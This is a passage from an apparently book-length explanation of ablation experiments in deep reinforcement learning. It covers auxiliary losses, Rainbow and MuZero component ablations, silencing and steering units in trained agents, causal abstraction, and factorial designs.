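The auxiliary heads do not choose actions, so if removing an auxiliary loss changes the agent's behaviour, the loss must have affected that behaviour by changing the rest of the network during training.

### How an auxiliary loss can change the agent

Designers usually add an auxiliary loss to put useful information into the representation. For example, if apples and lemons give different rewards, a network trained to predict rewards must learn to distinguish them, perhaps long before the agent has collected enough of either to learn the difference without the auxiliary loss.

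The loss can also help by regularising the encoder. Any extra training objective restricts the representations the encoder can learn, which may stop it from fitting chance patterns in the agent's early experience, even if the information it trains the encoder to represent is useless.

Finally, the auxiliary loss changes how far the encoder moves at each update. Suppose the training code scales any gradient longer than 10 down to length 10. If the reinforcement learning gradient has length 8 and the auxiliary gradient is at right angles to it with length 12, their sum has length 14.4. Scaling the sum down to 10 multiplies both gradients by 0.69, so the reinforcement learning part falls from 8 to 5.5. The auxiliary loss has in effect cut the learning rate for the main task by almost a third. If that rate was too high, the agent would improve regardless of what the auxiliary task was.

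Three controls help to separate these explanations:

| Control | What it keeps | What it means if the gain remains |
|---|---|---|
| Block the auxiliary gradient before it reaches the encoder | The extra head and its training | The loss did not help by shaping the representation |
| Shuffle the auxiliary targets among observations | An extra gradient and an extra demand on the encoder | The information in the targets was not needed |
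| Drop the loss and adjust the learning rate until the encoder moves as far per update as before | The size of the updates | The size of the updates was enough |

An auxiliary head may shrink the main task's updates even when its gradient is blocked from reaching the encoder, because the gradient for the head's own weights can still count towards the gradient-clipping limit.

Shuffled targets play the same role as coin-toss rewards in RLVR. A head trained on them can learn to predict the average target, after which its gradient may be much smaller than the real task's, so an experimenter should also measure the gradient. The outputs of a random, untrained network would be a poor choice of meaningless target. They depend on the observation, so the encoder has to preserve information about it to predict them.

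### Learning to control pixels

*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced UNREAL, which adds three auxiliary losses to A3C, an algorithm that trains a policy and an estimate of the return together.

Pixel control, the best-known of the three, divided the central part of the image into a 20 × 20 grid and gave each cell an artificial reward equal to the average change in its pixels since the last frame. A network head used Q-learning to estimate how much change each action could lead to in each cell. The agent never acted on these estimates, so any benefit had to come through the shared network.

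For reward prediction, another head took three successive frames as input and predicted whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. Half of its training examples led to a reward, even when rewards were rare in the game. The remaining loss, value replay, applied the ordinary training of the return estimate to stored experience as well.

Across 13 levels of Labyrinth, a 3D world with mazes, fruit to collect and laser tag, A3C averaged 54% of an expert human's score and UNREAL averaged 87%. The median rose from 45% to 92%. (The paper describes the mean as more than doubling, but only the median did.) On average, UNREAL reached A3C's best score in a tenth as many steps. Each auxiliary loss helped when added to A3C on its own, and combinations helped more.

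The averages come from the best three runs at each point in training, out of a sweep over learning rates and other settings. This could overstate the performance of an agent whose results vary widely, but the researchers also plotted every run in the sweep, and UNREAL was better across the range. The sweep also makes the learning-rate explanation less likely, since A3C was also tested at a range of rates and judged by its best runs.

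Value replay trains the same value estimate towards the same kind of target, only more often. It still helped, which suggests that part of UNREAL's gain came from doing more training on each step of experience, and that an auxiliary loss can help without teaching the network something new.

The best evidence that the content of pixel control matters comes from a smaller experiment on three maze levels. Jaderberg and colleagues compared pixel control with two other auxiliary tasks, predicting how the pixels would change and reconstructing the current image. They retuned the learning rate and the loss weight for every method. Pixel control did best, followed by predicting changes. Reconstruction sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than plain A3C, so an extra gradient is not enough to improve an agent in these mazes. The researchers suspect that reconstruction made the network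 use its capacity on irrelevant parts of the image, because rewarding objects were rarely in view. If so, reconstruction was harmful rather than neutral, and its results don't show what an extra gradient would do if its target were meaningless.

### A contrastive loss and a random crop

The next prominent claim for an auxiliary loss came from *CURL* (2020), which reported state-of-the-art data efficiency in learning from images and credited contrastive learning. The method cuts two random crops from the same observation and trains the encoder to recognise that they belong together. One crop gives a representation q and the other k₊. Crops from other observations give the remaining k_j, and the loss is

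L = −log [exp(qᵀWk₊) / Σ_j exp(qᵀWk_j)]

W is a learned matrix, and the sum includes k₊. The loss is small when q matches its own partner much better than it matches the others.

As *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) explains, CURL makes two changes to SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous control. It adds the contrastive loss, and it trains the agent itself on randomly altered images, a technique called image augmentation. Comparing CURL with plain SAC therefore cannot show which of the changes helped.

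Two papers from the same month kept the augmentation but dropped the auxiliary loss. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020) introduced RAD, which improved SAC's scores fourfold on a set of simulated control tasks without any auxiliary task. On the walking task, random cropping was by far the most effective single augmentation. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus, 2020) introduced DrQ, which averages the Q-value over two altered copies of each image, and reported that it surpassed contrastive learning.

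These results greatly weakened the case for the contrastive loss, but RAD and DrQ differ from CURL in more than the missing loss. RAD mostly shifts the image within a larger frame instead of cropping it, and DrQ also changes how the agent computes its Q-values. In *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) isolated the loss's effect by training SAC with exactly CURL's cropping and no contrastive loss. They trained for 100,000 steps, using ten seeds on each of six simulated control tasks.

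To combine the tasks, they calculated how many standard deviations each method's score lay above or below the average of all the methods, and added up the results:

| Method | Augmentation | Auxiliary loss | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | None | None | −8.868 |
| SAC with CURL's crop | Random crop | None | 0.986 |
| CURL | Random crop | Contrastive | 1.128 |
| RAD | Mostly random translation | None | 5.310 |
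| DrQ | Random shift, two copies | None | 6.028 |

Cropping raised the combined score by 9.85, and the contrastive loss added only 0.14, even though the agent with the loss had twice as many encoder updates. In this setup, the auxiliary loss gives the encoder an additional update for every batch of data.

The loss may have affected individual tasks even if the combined difference is near zero. CURL scored higher on three of the six tasks and lower on the other three. It scored 730 against 541 on catching a ball in a cup, and 472 against 563 on swinging up a pole. But the standard deviations across seeds on these two tasks were between 90 and 306 points, so even the larger gap could be partly chance.

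### Nineteen losses and their weights

Li and colleagues tested 19 auxiliary losses or hand-made pairs in the same way, and 11 of them did no better than cropping alone. Two were worse than SAC without augmentation. Predicting the reward was among the most helpful, with a combined score of 3.826, and DINO, a contrastive-style loss, reached 3.957. Since all 19 supplied an extra gradient, the wide range of outcomes is evidence that the content of the task matters. But none of the 19 had a meaningless target, so it is unclear how much of the gain from the successful losses came from their content.

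The weight of a loss can matter as much as its content. One of the pairs predicted the representation of the next image, a list of 50 numbers, together with the reward, a single number. The first version averaged the error over all 51 numbers, which gave the reward about 2% of the weight. When Li and colleagues kept the same two predictions but gave each half the weight, the agent's score on making a simulated cheetah run rose from 12 to 216. An experimenter who tested only the first version might have concluded that predicting rewards and future images is useless for running.

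The same problem affects the losses that failed. Li and colleagues used one learning rate for all the control tasks, and a separate test on the cheetah task suggested that a smaller rate for the auxiliary losses might have worked better. They partly addressed this with an evolutionary search over many combinations of losses and weights. The best combination across the six tasks scored 5.502, slightly above RAD and below DrQ. They concluded that auxiliary losses bring no meaningful improvement over well-designed augmentation.

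That is a sound conclusion about how to get a high score, but the comparison behind it does not ablate the losses that the search found, because RAD and DrQ used different augmentation. The searched agent cropped its images only slightly, from 88 or 89 pixels across to 84. The nearest agent without auxiliary losses cropped from 88 to 84 and scored only 0.160. Compared with that agent, the losses made a large difference, especially on walking, where the score rose from 192 to 697. The search chose its weights on these same tasks, so the gain is probably inflated. Still, a part can have a large effect in one system even when another system does equally well without it, and explaining why this particular agent walks well depends on the effect in its own system.

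On seven Atari games, however, Li and colleagues found that augmentation lowered the combined score from 2.065 to −2.223. Image reconstruction, which had been slightly worse than cropping alone on the control tasks, was the only auxiliary loss that clearly beat the baseline. On a real robot arm that had to reach for a cube, the agent failed to learn without augmentation, and plain cropping beat CURL, the searched losses and DrQ. The evidence therefore supports claims about a specific loss, task, augmentation and weight, but doesn't establish whether auxiliary losses help reinforcement learning in general.

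### Taking Rainbow apart

*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) contains the classic ablation of parts of the algorithm and network. Hessel and colleagues combined six published improvements to DQN, the original deep Q-learning agent, and trained the combination on 57 Atari games. With each game scored so that 0% is random play and 100% is a human expert, DQN's median score was 79% and Rainbow's was 223%. They then removed each component in turn, keeping the other five.

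| Component | What it does | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised replay | Trains more often on stored experience that the network predicted badly | Large drop in the median |
| Multi-step learning | Counts the actual rewards of the next three steps before relying on an estimate | Large drop in the median, both early and late |
| Distributional learning | Predicts the range of possible returns instead of their average | No difference for 40 million frames, then slower progress |
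| Noisy nets | Explores through learned noise in the network instead of occasional random moves | Lower median; large drops in several games, small gains in others |
| Dueling network | Estimates the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action | No significant difference overall |
| Double Q-learning | Uses one network to pick an action and another to evaluate it, which curbs overestimates | Little difference in the median; mixed across games |

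The first two rows are the most secure. Full Rainbow did better than both of those ablated agents in 53 of the 57 games.

The null result for the dueling network is weaker than it looks, because the median can stay the same even when a component changes the scores in many games. For example, it would not move if a component doubled the score in ten games above the median and halved it in ten games below. Something like this may have happened here, since Hessel and colleagues report that the dueling network perhaps helped in games where the agent was already better than humans and did some harm where it was worse.

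Removing double Q-learning from Rainbow had little effect, possibly because the distributional component could only represent returns between −10 and 10, while the agent's actual returns were often higher. An agent that predicts a return of at most 10 when the true figure is 14 is underestimating, so it has little need for a component that prevents overestimates. "Rainbow: Combining Improvements in Deep Reinforcement Learning" suggests that double Q-learning might matter more if the range were wider. The small effect therefore applies to Rainbow with this range and does not show that double Q-learning is unnecessary in other agents.

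Removing distributional learning from Rainbow probably changed what the agent trained on as well as what it predicted. Rainbow used the error in the predicted distribution to choose which experience to replay, and without a distribution the agent needs some other measure.

### What later ablations changed

*Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020) estimates that the evidence for Rainbow took about 34,200 GPU hours to produce, assuming five runs per game. The paper used much smaller tasks, which allowed 100 runs per agent on four classic control problems and 10 on five miniature Atari games. It tested each component both by adding it alone to DQN and by removing it from Rainbow.

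The full Rainbow combination was again the best choice overall. But adding distributional learning to plain DQN sometimes hurt performance, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes raised the score, for example in a miniature version of the game Seaquest. Hessel and colleagues had found distributional learning to be the third most important component.

DQN usually trains with the Huber loss, which gives large errors less weight than squared error does. When Obando-Ceron and Castro used squared error instead, DQN did much better on all their tasks, and sometimes better than full Rainbow. Removing Rainbow's components one by one could not have revealed this, because the loss was not one of them.

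*Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) makes a similar point about the network. It removes components one at a time from a newer agent built on Rainbow, using five Atari games and four seeds. Impala, a larger image-processing network, had the largest effect, 142% on the average of the middle half of the scores. Rainbow and all its ablated versions had used DQN's small network. But adding Impala to Rainbow gave a score of 6.3, compared with 7.7 for the complete new agent, so the network does not account for all of the new agent's performance.

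The ranking by Hessel and colleagues is therefore best read as describing one agent on one set of games. Prioritised replay and multi-step learning may well matter for other agents or games, but the original ablation does not show how much.

### Planning while learning and planning while acting

Some components do several jobs, and removing them completely does not show which job mattered. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games and Atari games, learns a model of its environment and uses it to search through possible future moves. This search both chooses the agent's actions and provides training targets for the policy network.

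Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, switched these uses on and off separately. They tested each version on eight tasks, including 9 × 9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a simulated humanoid, with ten seeds per task. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%.

| Version | Search provides learning targets | Search picks actions in training | Search picks actions in testing | Median score |
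|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | No, looks one step ahead | No | No | 46.7% |
| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| Data | No, looks one step ahead | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Using search only to provide the targets improved learning by about 22 points, and using it only to pick actions during training improved learning by 20 points. The second agent learned in the same way as the One-Step agent, but from better experience. Hamrick and colleagues could not have told these effects apart by comparing only full MuZero with One-Step.

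Hamrick and colleagues also tested a version that used search for both purposes in training but not in testing. It learns exactly as full MuZero does, so any difference between the two comes from planning at test time. This comparison is a test-time ablation, while the comparisons among the other versions are training ablations. They concluded that planning is most useful during learning. They also varied the search depth and found that looking only two steps ahead worked surprisingly well, even in Go.

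These results bear on why MuZero makes a good move in Go. Often the better explanation may be that search found such moves to be good during training and the policy network learned to propose them at once, rather than that MuZero looked many moves ahead before playing. To find out for a particular move, one would have to turn off search in that position and see whether the agent still plays it.

### The same score from different behaviour

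Nearly all of these experiments measured the score, or how quickly it rose. The score is the right measure for choosing a component, but it doesn't always reflect changes in how the agent solves the task, as with the two T-maze agents.

A simple additional measure is how often two agents would act differently in the same situation. Let d be the share of recorded situations in which they choose different actions. Agents from the same recipe also differ, so the figure that matters is

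d(full, ablated) − d(full, full′)

where full′ is another full agent with a different seed. Suppose that two full Rainbow agents disagree in 30% of situations. If a full agent and one without the dueling network disagree in 31%, the component has hardly changed the choice of actions. If they disagree in 50%, it has changed a great deal, even if the median score is the same. The recordings should include situations that each kind of agent gets into, since an agent may behave oddly in places that only the other one visits.

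Disagreement shows that behaviour has changed but not how. To find out how, the experimenter needs measures suited to the suspected effect. For noisy nets, one could count the different rooms the agent enters in a game that requires exploration. In Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them, one could count the pushes that make the puzzle unsolvable, with and without search. Two agents can have similar scores for a while and fail differently later if one rarely makes such pushes and the other often makes them on the easier puzzles.

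*Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) suggests that weighting the pixel control loss too heavily could bias the representation towards whatever changes the pixels most, and so draw the agent to places full of random movement. This conjecture is easy to test in Labyrinth, where some walls and floors shimmer, by training agents with several weights on the loss and measuring how long each spends facing the shimmering surfaces. The score alone might not show the effect, because an agent in a level with plenty of time could waste some of it this way and still collect all the fruit.

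Test-time interventions can show whether an auxiliary loss changed the cues an agent relies on. In one of the laser-tag levels, the opponents' colours vary at random between episodes to stop agents from using colour to find them. An experimenter could instead keep the colours fixed while training agents with and without reward prediction, then swap the colours at test time. If only the agents trained with reward prediction started missing their opponents, the loss would have made them rely on colour, regardless of its effect on their training scores.

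Differences in learning speed make such comparisons harder. Li and colleagues stopped training at 100,000 steps, when many agents were still improving, and UNREAL learned about ten times as fast as A3C. After equal training, one agent may be clumsier only because it has learned less. It helps to compare the agents again at the points where they reach the same score. If their routes or the cues they use still differ, a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the difference. *Beyond The Rainbow* measures attributes other than score in its ablated agents, both during and after training.

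## What does switching off part of a trained network show?

To find out whether particular units made the T-maze agent steer by the floor, an experimenter has to interfere with its network while it runs. The network computes each action in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The experimenter pauses the computation at one layer, overwrites some of its activations, and lets the later layers continue from the altered list, leaving the weights unchanged.

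The smallest target is a single unit, which is one number in the list. In networks that process images, experimenters often target a channel, a group of units that detect the same pattern at different places in the image. Networks can also spread a piece of information over many units, and then the target is a direction, a weighted combination of activations. One formula covers both units and directions:

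a′ = a + (c − v·a)v

Here a is the list of activations, v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and v·a is the amount of activation along v. The formula sets that amount to c and does not change anything at right angles to v. For a single unit, v is 1 in that unit's place and 0 elsewhere, so the unit's activation becomes c.

### Zero, an average or a borrowed value

The replacement value c is usually zero, the average, or a value from another episode, as with observation channels. Suppose a unit in a platform-game agent has an activation h of 8 when a hazard is ahead and 2 when the way is clear, and each happens half the time. The agent jumps with probability σ(h − 5), where σ is the logistic function.

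| Replacement for h | Jump rate, hazard ahead | Jump rate, way clear |
|---|---|---|
| None (full agent) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Zero | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average activation, 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Activation from a random moment in another episode | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the two replacements other than zero, the agent jumps as often as before but no longer at the right moments, which suggests that the unit distinguishes hazards from clear ground. Replacing the unit's activation with zero removes this distinction too, but it also pushes the agent towards staying on the ground, because the activation is never that low in normal play. An experimenter who used only zero would see the agent stop jumping and might conclude that the unit makes it jump.

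The last two rows show the same rates for different reasons. The average leaves the agent undecided at every step, while a borrowed activation makes it decide firmly but get half its decisions wrong. Borrowed activations are also values that the later layers have received before, though they may still clash with the rest of the list, for example if this unit signals a hazard while its neighbours signal a clear path. As with masked inputs, some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar combination, so a result that holds for several replacements is more convincing.

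### Controllers with missing units

In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) trained agents on three control tasks, then silenced units by setting them to zero. The tasks were moving a cart to swing up a pole and balance it, swinging up a pendulum without a cart, and balancing a pole on a cart with no swing-up. The policy network had 400 units in its first hidden layer and 300 in its second. The researchers silenced blocks of neighbouring units covering between 5% and 90% of a layer. The table shows how silencing 30% of a layer affected the return.

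| Task | First layer silenced | Second layer silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Swing up and balance on a cart | Mostly lower; sometimes unchanged or higher | Much lower |
| Swing up a pendulum | Mostly lower; sometimes unchanged or higher | Often unchanged or higher; much lower in a few cases |
| Balance on a cart | Unchanged | Much lower, with few exceptions |

On the balancing task, switching off even half of the first layer generally did no harm. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the network had spare capacity or that other units carried the same information. Where the return rose, they suspect that some units had been interfering with each other. Chance could also explain some of the gains. Each return appears to come from a single recorded episode, so if the starting position varied, a few of the dozens of ablated agents might have beaten the intact one by luck.

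Meyes and colleagues also propose that the first layer represents how to swing up a pole and the second how to control a cart, since damage to the first layer mainly affected the swing-up tasks and damage to the second mainly affected the cart tasks. That is a lot to infer from three tasks. Each task had its own training run, so the "first layer" is a different layer in each row of the table. Balancing a pole that is already upright may also be so easy that half a layer is enough. They acknowledge that using one agent design and three tasks strongly limits how far their results generalise.

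The recordings of the damaged agents are more useful for explaining behaviour. Two ablations on the first task each cut the return to about half, so the return alone would not have distinguished them. In the recordings, one agent swung the pole up, held it briefly, dropped it and tried again. The other also dropped the pole, but then left it spinning at high speed until the episode ended.

### Blinding an agent to one hazard

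An ablation is much more informative when the experimenter predicts which behaviour will fail. In CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, the agent has to dodge buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin. In 2020, researchers trained an agent that failed only about one level in 200, then looked inside its network for directions that corresponded to particular objects. They used attribution, which estimates how much each activation contributes to an output, here the agent's prediction of its own success.

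They then made the agent blind to one object at a time by changing the weights W that read the layer's activations:

W′ = W(I − vvᵀ)

I is the matrix that leaves a list unchanged, so the new weights remove whatever lies along v. This has the same effect as setting c to zero at every step. Each direction consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the edit was almost the same as deleting that channel. The researchers tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it hit each time it failed.

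| Cause of failure | Original agent | Blind to buzzsaws | Blind to left-moving enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several causes or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Each edit greatly increased the predicted kind of failure and had little effect on most of the others. General damage is unlikely to produce this pattern, because it should make the agent hit everything more often. The researchers reported no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities, but under the second edit, failures on right-moving enemies rose from about 12 levels to 97, which is too large an increase to be due to chance. This is probably because enemies can turn round, so an agent that fails to notice an enemy moving left may hit it once it is moving right.

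The researchers also measured how completely the edit blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When they made the buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the original agent failed on them in 32.20% of levels, an increase of 31.83 points. The edit increased failures by 12.39 points, or about 39% as much. Repeating the procedure raised this to about 50% at most before other abilities suffered. The removed channel therefore contributed to dodging, but the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

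### When other parts take over

Other parts of a network can compensate for an ablated part without further training. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated, which they called the Hydra effect. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might teach a network to cope with missing parts.

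Compensation can hide much of a part's contribution. Suppose that part A adds 3 to the score of an action and part B adds 1, for a total of 4. When the experimenter removes A, B's contribution rises to 3.5 because B receives A's output as input. The total falls by only 0.5, which is the net effect of removing A after B compensates. To measure A's direct contribution in the intact agent, the experimenter can remove A while holding B at its original activation, and the total then falls by 3.

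Information can also bypass the part that was removed. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, trained an agent to find cheese in a maze and then removed the output of its last image-processing layer. The agent could still solve mazes, but it needed more steps on average. The network has skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, and these probably let the location of the cheese through. Keeping just two of the filters feeding each of the layer's output channels restored performance fully, so a small part of the layer was enough. The researchers tested the agent on only 20 mazes and call their results preliminary.

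### Random damage as a control

Compensation makes a part look less important than it is, whereas unspecific damage makes it look more important. The usual control for such damage is to remove random sets of units of the same size from the same layer and measure the same behaviour. The part's specific effect is

mean B(random set removed) − B(chosen part removed)

where B is a measure that falls when the agent does worse. The random sets also provide a significance test. If k of N random sets do at least as much damage as the chosen part, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1), so an experimenter needs at least 99 random sets to reach 0.01. The sets should match the chosen part in activity as well as size, because removing units that are nearly always silent does nothing and would make any active part look special.

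In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) used this control to test an idea from neuroscience. Mammals have grid cells, neurons that fire at points forming a hexagonal grid as the animal moves around. Many neuroscientists think these cells help an animal track its position from its own movements (path integration) and work out a direct route to a remembered place.

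Banino and colleagues first trained a network on path integration by showing it the correct answers, and 129 of the 512 units in one of its layers developed grid-like activity. They then built a similar network into a navigation agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent received the layer's current activations and a "goal code", a copy of the activations from the last time it reached the goal.

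When they silenced the most grid-like quarter of the units in the goal code, the agent scored an average of 126.1. Silencing a random quarter gave 152.5, and silencing units with patchy but not grid-like activity gave 151.7. The specific effect of the grid-like units was therefore about 26 points. (The paper's main text describes the 152.5 as the result of silencing non-grid units, while its supplement says that the units were random. With the third figure so close, the conclusion is the same either way.)

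The intact agent scored 289 in the same kind of arena. Taken at face value, random damage lowered the score by about 137 points, and targeting grid-like units lowered it by only 26 more. The comparison is rough because the researchers trained the lesioned networks with incomplete goal codes, which would have made them less sensitive to missing units, much as de Haan and colleagues' policy learned to cope with masked inputs. Banino and colleagues suggest that this explains the lesion's relatively mild effect. Without the controls, they could have attributed the whole drop to the grid-like units.

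The same control gave a different result in another network. In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) trained a network of 4,096 units on path integration alone, without reinforcement learning. Removing the most grid-like units did about as much harm as removing random ones. Removing units from a group of 604 whose joint activity formed a torus, a doughnut shape, did far more harm. Most units in this group had striped activity patterns, and only 56 were among the 604 most grid-like units, compared with about 89 expected by chance. So a conspicuous pattern of activity is a poor guide to which units matter, at least in this network. Banino and colleagues damaged the memory of a goal and measured how well the agent returned to it, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

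### Why the grid-like units were there

Lesioning a trained network cannot explain why its units developed as they did. Banino and colleagues trained their path-integration network 100 times with new seeds and found grid-like units every time, making up 23% of the layer on average, so the outcome was reliable for this training recipe. But the units did not appear in networks trained without regularisation such as dropout, which showed that the task alone did not produce them.

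Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues have since pressed this point much further, first in 2022 and again in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). They report that networks trained on path integration almost always learn the task, but almost never develop grid-like units unless the researchers add them by means unrelated to path integration. Defenders of the path-integration models replied that the results fit earlier theory, since grid-like units appear robustly under the conditions where the theory predicts them and not under others. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote the 2023 paper partly to answer this reply.

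Both sides accept that some networks learn path integration without grid-like units. They disagree about whether the conditions that produce such units follow from a principle or were chosen to obtain them. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes another model that tracks its position without grid-like units, but cautions that this does not rule out a role for grid cells in animals. None of this undermines the lesion result, because Banino and colleagues' agent can depend on units that other models don't need, just as the two-maze agent depended on the floor.

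### Adding instead of removing

In one test, Banino and colleagues replaced the agent's goal code with the code for another place in the arena. The agent went straight to that place and circled it, although no goal was there. General damage might make an agent wander, but it would be unlikely to send it directly to a place the experimenter had chosen. Inserting or strengthening a representation, often called steering, tests whether that representation can produce a particular behaviour, whereas silencing units tests whether the agent needs them.

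Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used steering to find out whether a Sokoban agent plans ahead. Unlike MuZero, this agent has no built-in search and no explicit model of the game. Its network has three recurrent layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on the numbers at each square. One kind of probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto that square, and from which side, while the other predicted whether a box would leave it, and in which direction. Both did far better than probes given only the board.

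Accurate probes show that the network contains information about future moves, but not that it uses this information. For each possible answer k, such as "never" or "from the left", a probe has a list of weights w_k, and the researchers added it to the activations g at a chosen square:

g′ = g + w_k

They built levels with a long route and a short one, which the agent normally took. They then added the "never" weights along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

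| Route changed | Layer | Success with probe weights | Success with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% ± 32.7 |
| Agent's | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% ± 36.8 |
| Agent's | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% ± 37.9 |
| Box's | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| Box's | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| Box's | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The probe weights worked better in every row, but the random weights used as a control succeeded surprisingly often. Each figure is an average over five sets of weights. For the spread to be 37.9 around a mean of 27.8, at least one random set must have succeeded in more than 60% of levels. Perhaps a strong disturbance along the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid that route, whatever the disturbance represents. The last row is the best evidence, because random weights there almost never made the agent push the box the long way round.

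Bush and colleagues also read out the agent's plan after the intervention and show examples in which the plan had switched to the long route. When they made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved during the wait, as expected if the network was still planning. Together, these results support the claim that the agent forms plans and acts on them. Steering alone shows that a strong change to the representation can change the agent's route. To test whether the agent needs the representation, an experimenter could remove the probes' directions from every square and see whether the agent fails on levels that require foresight, with removal of random directions as the control.

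In 2023, Mini and colleagues studied an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. They identified eleven channels in its network that tracked the location of the cheese. By altering these channels they could control where the agent went, but only partly, perhaps because the network also represented the location elsewhere.

Steering can also fail outright, as it did in preliminary work on an agent that plays the survival game Craftax. Probes accurately predicted the agent's supposed current goal, but probes trained only on the game's observations did just as well. Adding the probe weights did not make the agent pursue a different goal. The probes had probably found information about the situation that predicts the next task, rather than a goal that the network was using.

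### From "used" to "used for what"

Even a clean ablation leaves open what the part computes. The CoinRun agent hit buzzsaws after losing one channel, which would happen if the channel represented buzzsaws. It would also happen if the channel represented a need to jump that buzzsaws usually trigger. The theory of causal abstraction offers a way to separate such hypotheses. The experimenter writes down a simple model M of the decision, in which a variable V stands for whatever the part supposedly represents. The next step is to run the agent in one situation, the base, while inserting the part's activation h from another, the source. If the hypothesis is right, the agent should act as the simple model does when V takes its value from the source:

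π(base, with h from source) = M(base, with V from source)

The share of pairs in which the two sides agree measures how well the hypothesis fits. Pairs are most useful when rival hypotheses predict different actions. For the CoinRun channel, the source could be a moment when a buzzsaw is in view but too far away to require a jump. Pairs in which V has the same value in both situations serve as a control. Swapping the activation in these pairs should change nothing, so any change in behaviour points to damage or to something else that the part represents.

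Banino and colleagues' false goal code fits this design, with the goal's location as V, and the agent passed the test. They also claim that the agent compares its present code with the goal code to work out a distance and a direction. The swap does not establish this, because an agent that had only learned which way to turn for each pair of codes would also have gone to the false goal. The researchers could decode distance and direction from the network that chose the actions, and the agent homed in on the goal somewhat more accurately when the decoding was more accurate (correlations of about 0.22 in magnitude). For stronger evidence, an experimenter could alter the decoded direction while leaving both codes unchanged, and check whether the agent turns by the corresponding angle.

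## What if several factors act together or replace one another?

Compensation inside a network is one example of an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on whether another is present. Interactions can make leave-one-out results badly understate what a group of parts does, or overstate it.

### Two worked cases

Suppose that a walking robot tends to learn to shuffle, and its designers suspect two penalties in the reward, A on energy use and B on hard footfalls. They train many agents with each combination and count how many shuffle. In the backup case, with invented figures, either penalty will do:

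| Share of agents that shuffle | Without A | With A | Effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without B | 10% | 80% | +70 |
| With B | 80% | 85% | +5 |

In the joint case, the shuffle needs both:

| Share of agents that shuffle | Without A | With A | Effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without B | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| With B | 10% | 90% | +80 |

The tables are symmetrical, so B has the same effects as A. In the backup case, removing either penalty from the full reward causes a 5-point drop, although the pair accounts for 75 points. A designer who had only the leave-one-out results would look for the cause elsewhere. In the joint case, each removal causes an 80-point drop, and the two drops add up to 160, twice what the pair accounts for.

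Reward terms that add up can produce both patterns, depending on their weights. In the maze with the wet tile, the dry route took three more steps, each of which reduced the reward by 1, so it was better only if the penalties on the short route came to more than 3. Suppose the short route has two hazards. If each carries a penalty of 5, either is enough to make the agent take the dry route, so each backs up the other and removing one changes nothing. If each carries a penalty of 2, only the two together exceed 3, so they act jointly and removing either sends the agent back to the short route.

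The two penalties in Verma's search agent may back each other up. If the penalty on searches and the penalty on repeated searches are each enough to prevent excessive searching, neither of his two unfinished ablations will show an effect, because each removes only one penalty.

### Training every combination

Write y₁₀ for the rate with A alone, y₀₁ for B alone, y₁₁ for both and y₀₀ for neither. The main effect of A is its average effect over the two settings of B, and the interaction is the difference between those two effects:

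main effect of A = ½[(y₁₀ − y₀₀) + (y₁₁ − y₀₁)]

interaction = y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀

The backup case has a main effect of 37.5 and an interaction of 85 − 80 − 80 + 10 = −65. The joint case has a main effect of 40 and an interaction of +80.

A full factorial design trains agents with every combination of components present or absent. For k components, that means 2ᵏ combinations, each trained once per seed. Rainbow's six components would require 64 combinations, whereas leave-one-out requires seven. A factorial design can, for example, separate the effect of PPO's update rule, which distinguishes it from its predecessor TRPO, from the effects of the coding details that usually accompany that rule.

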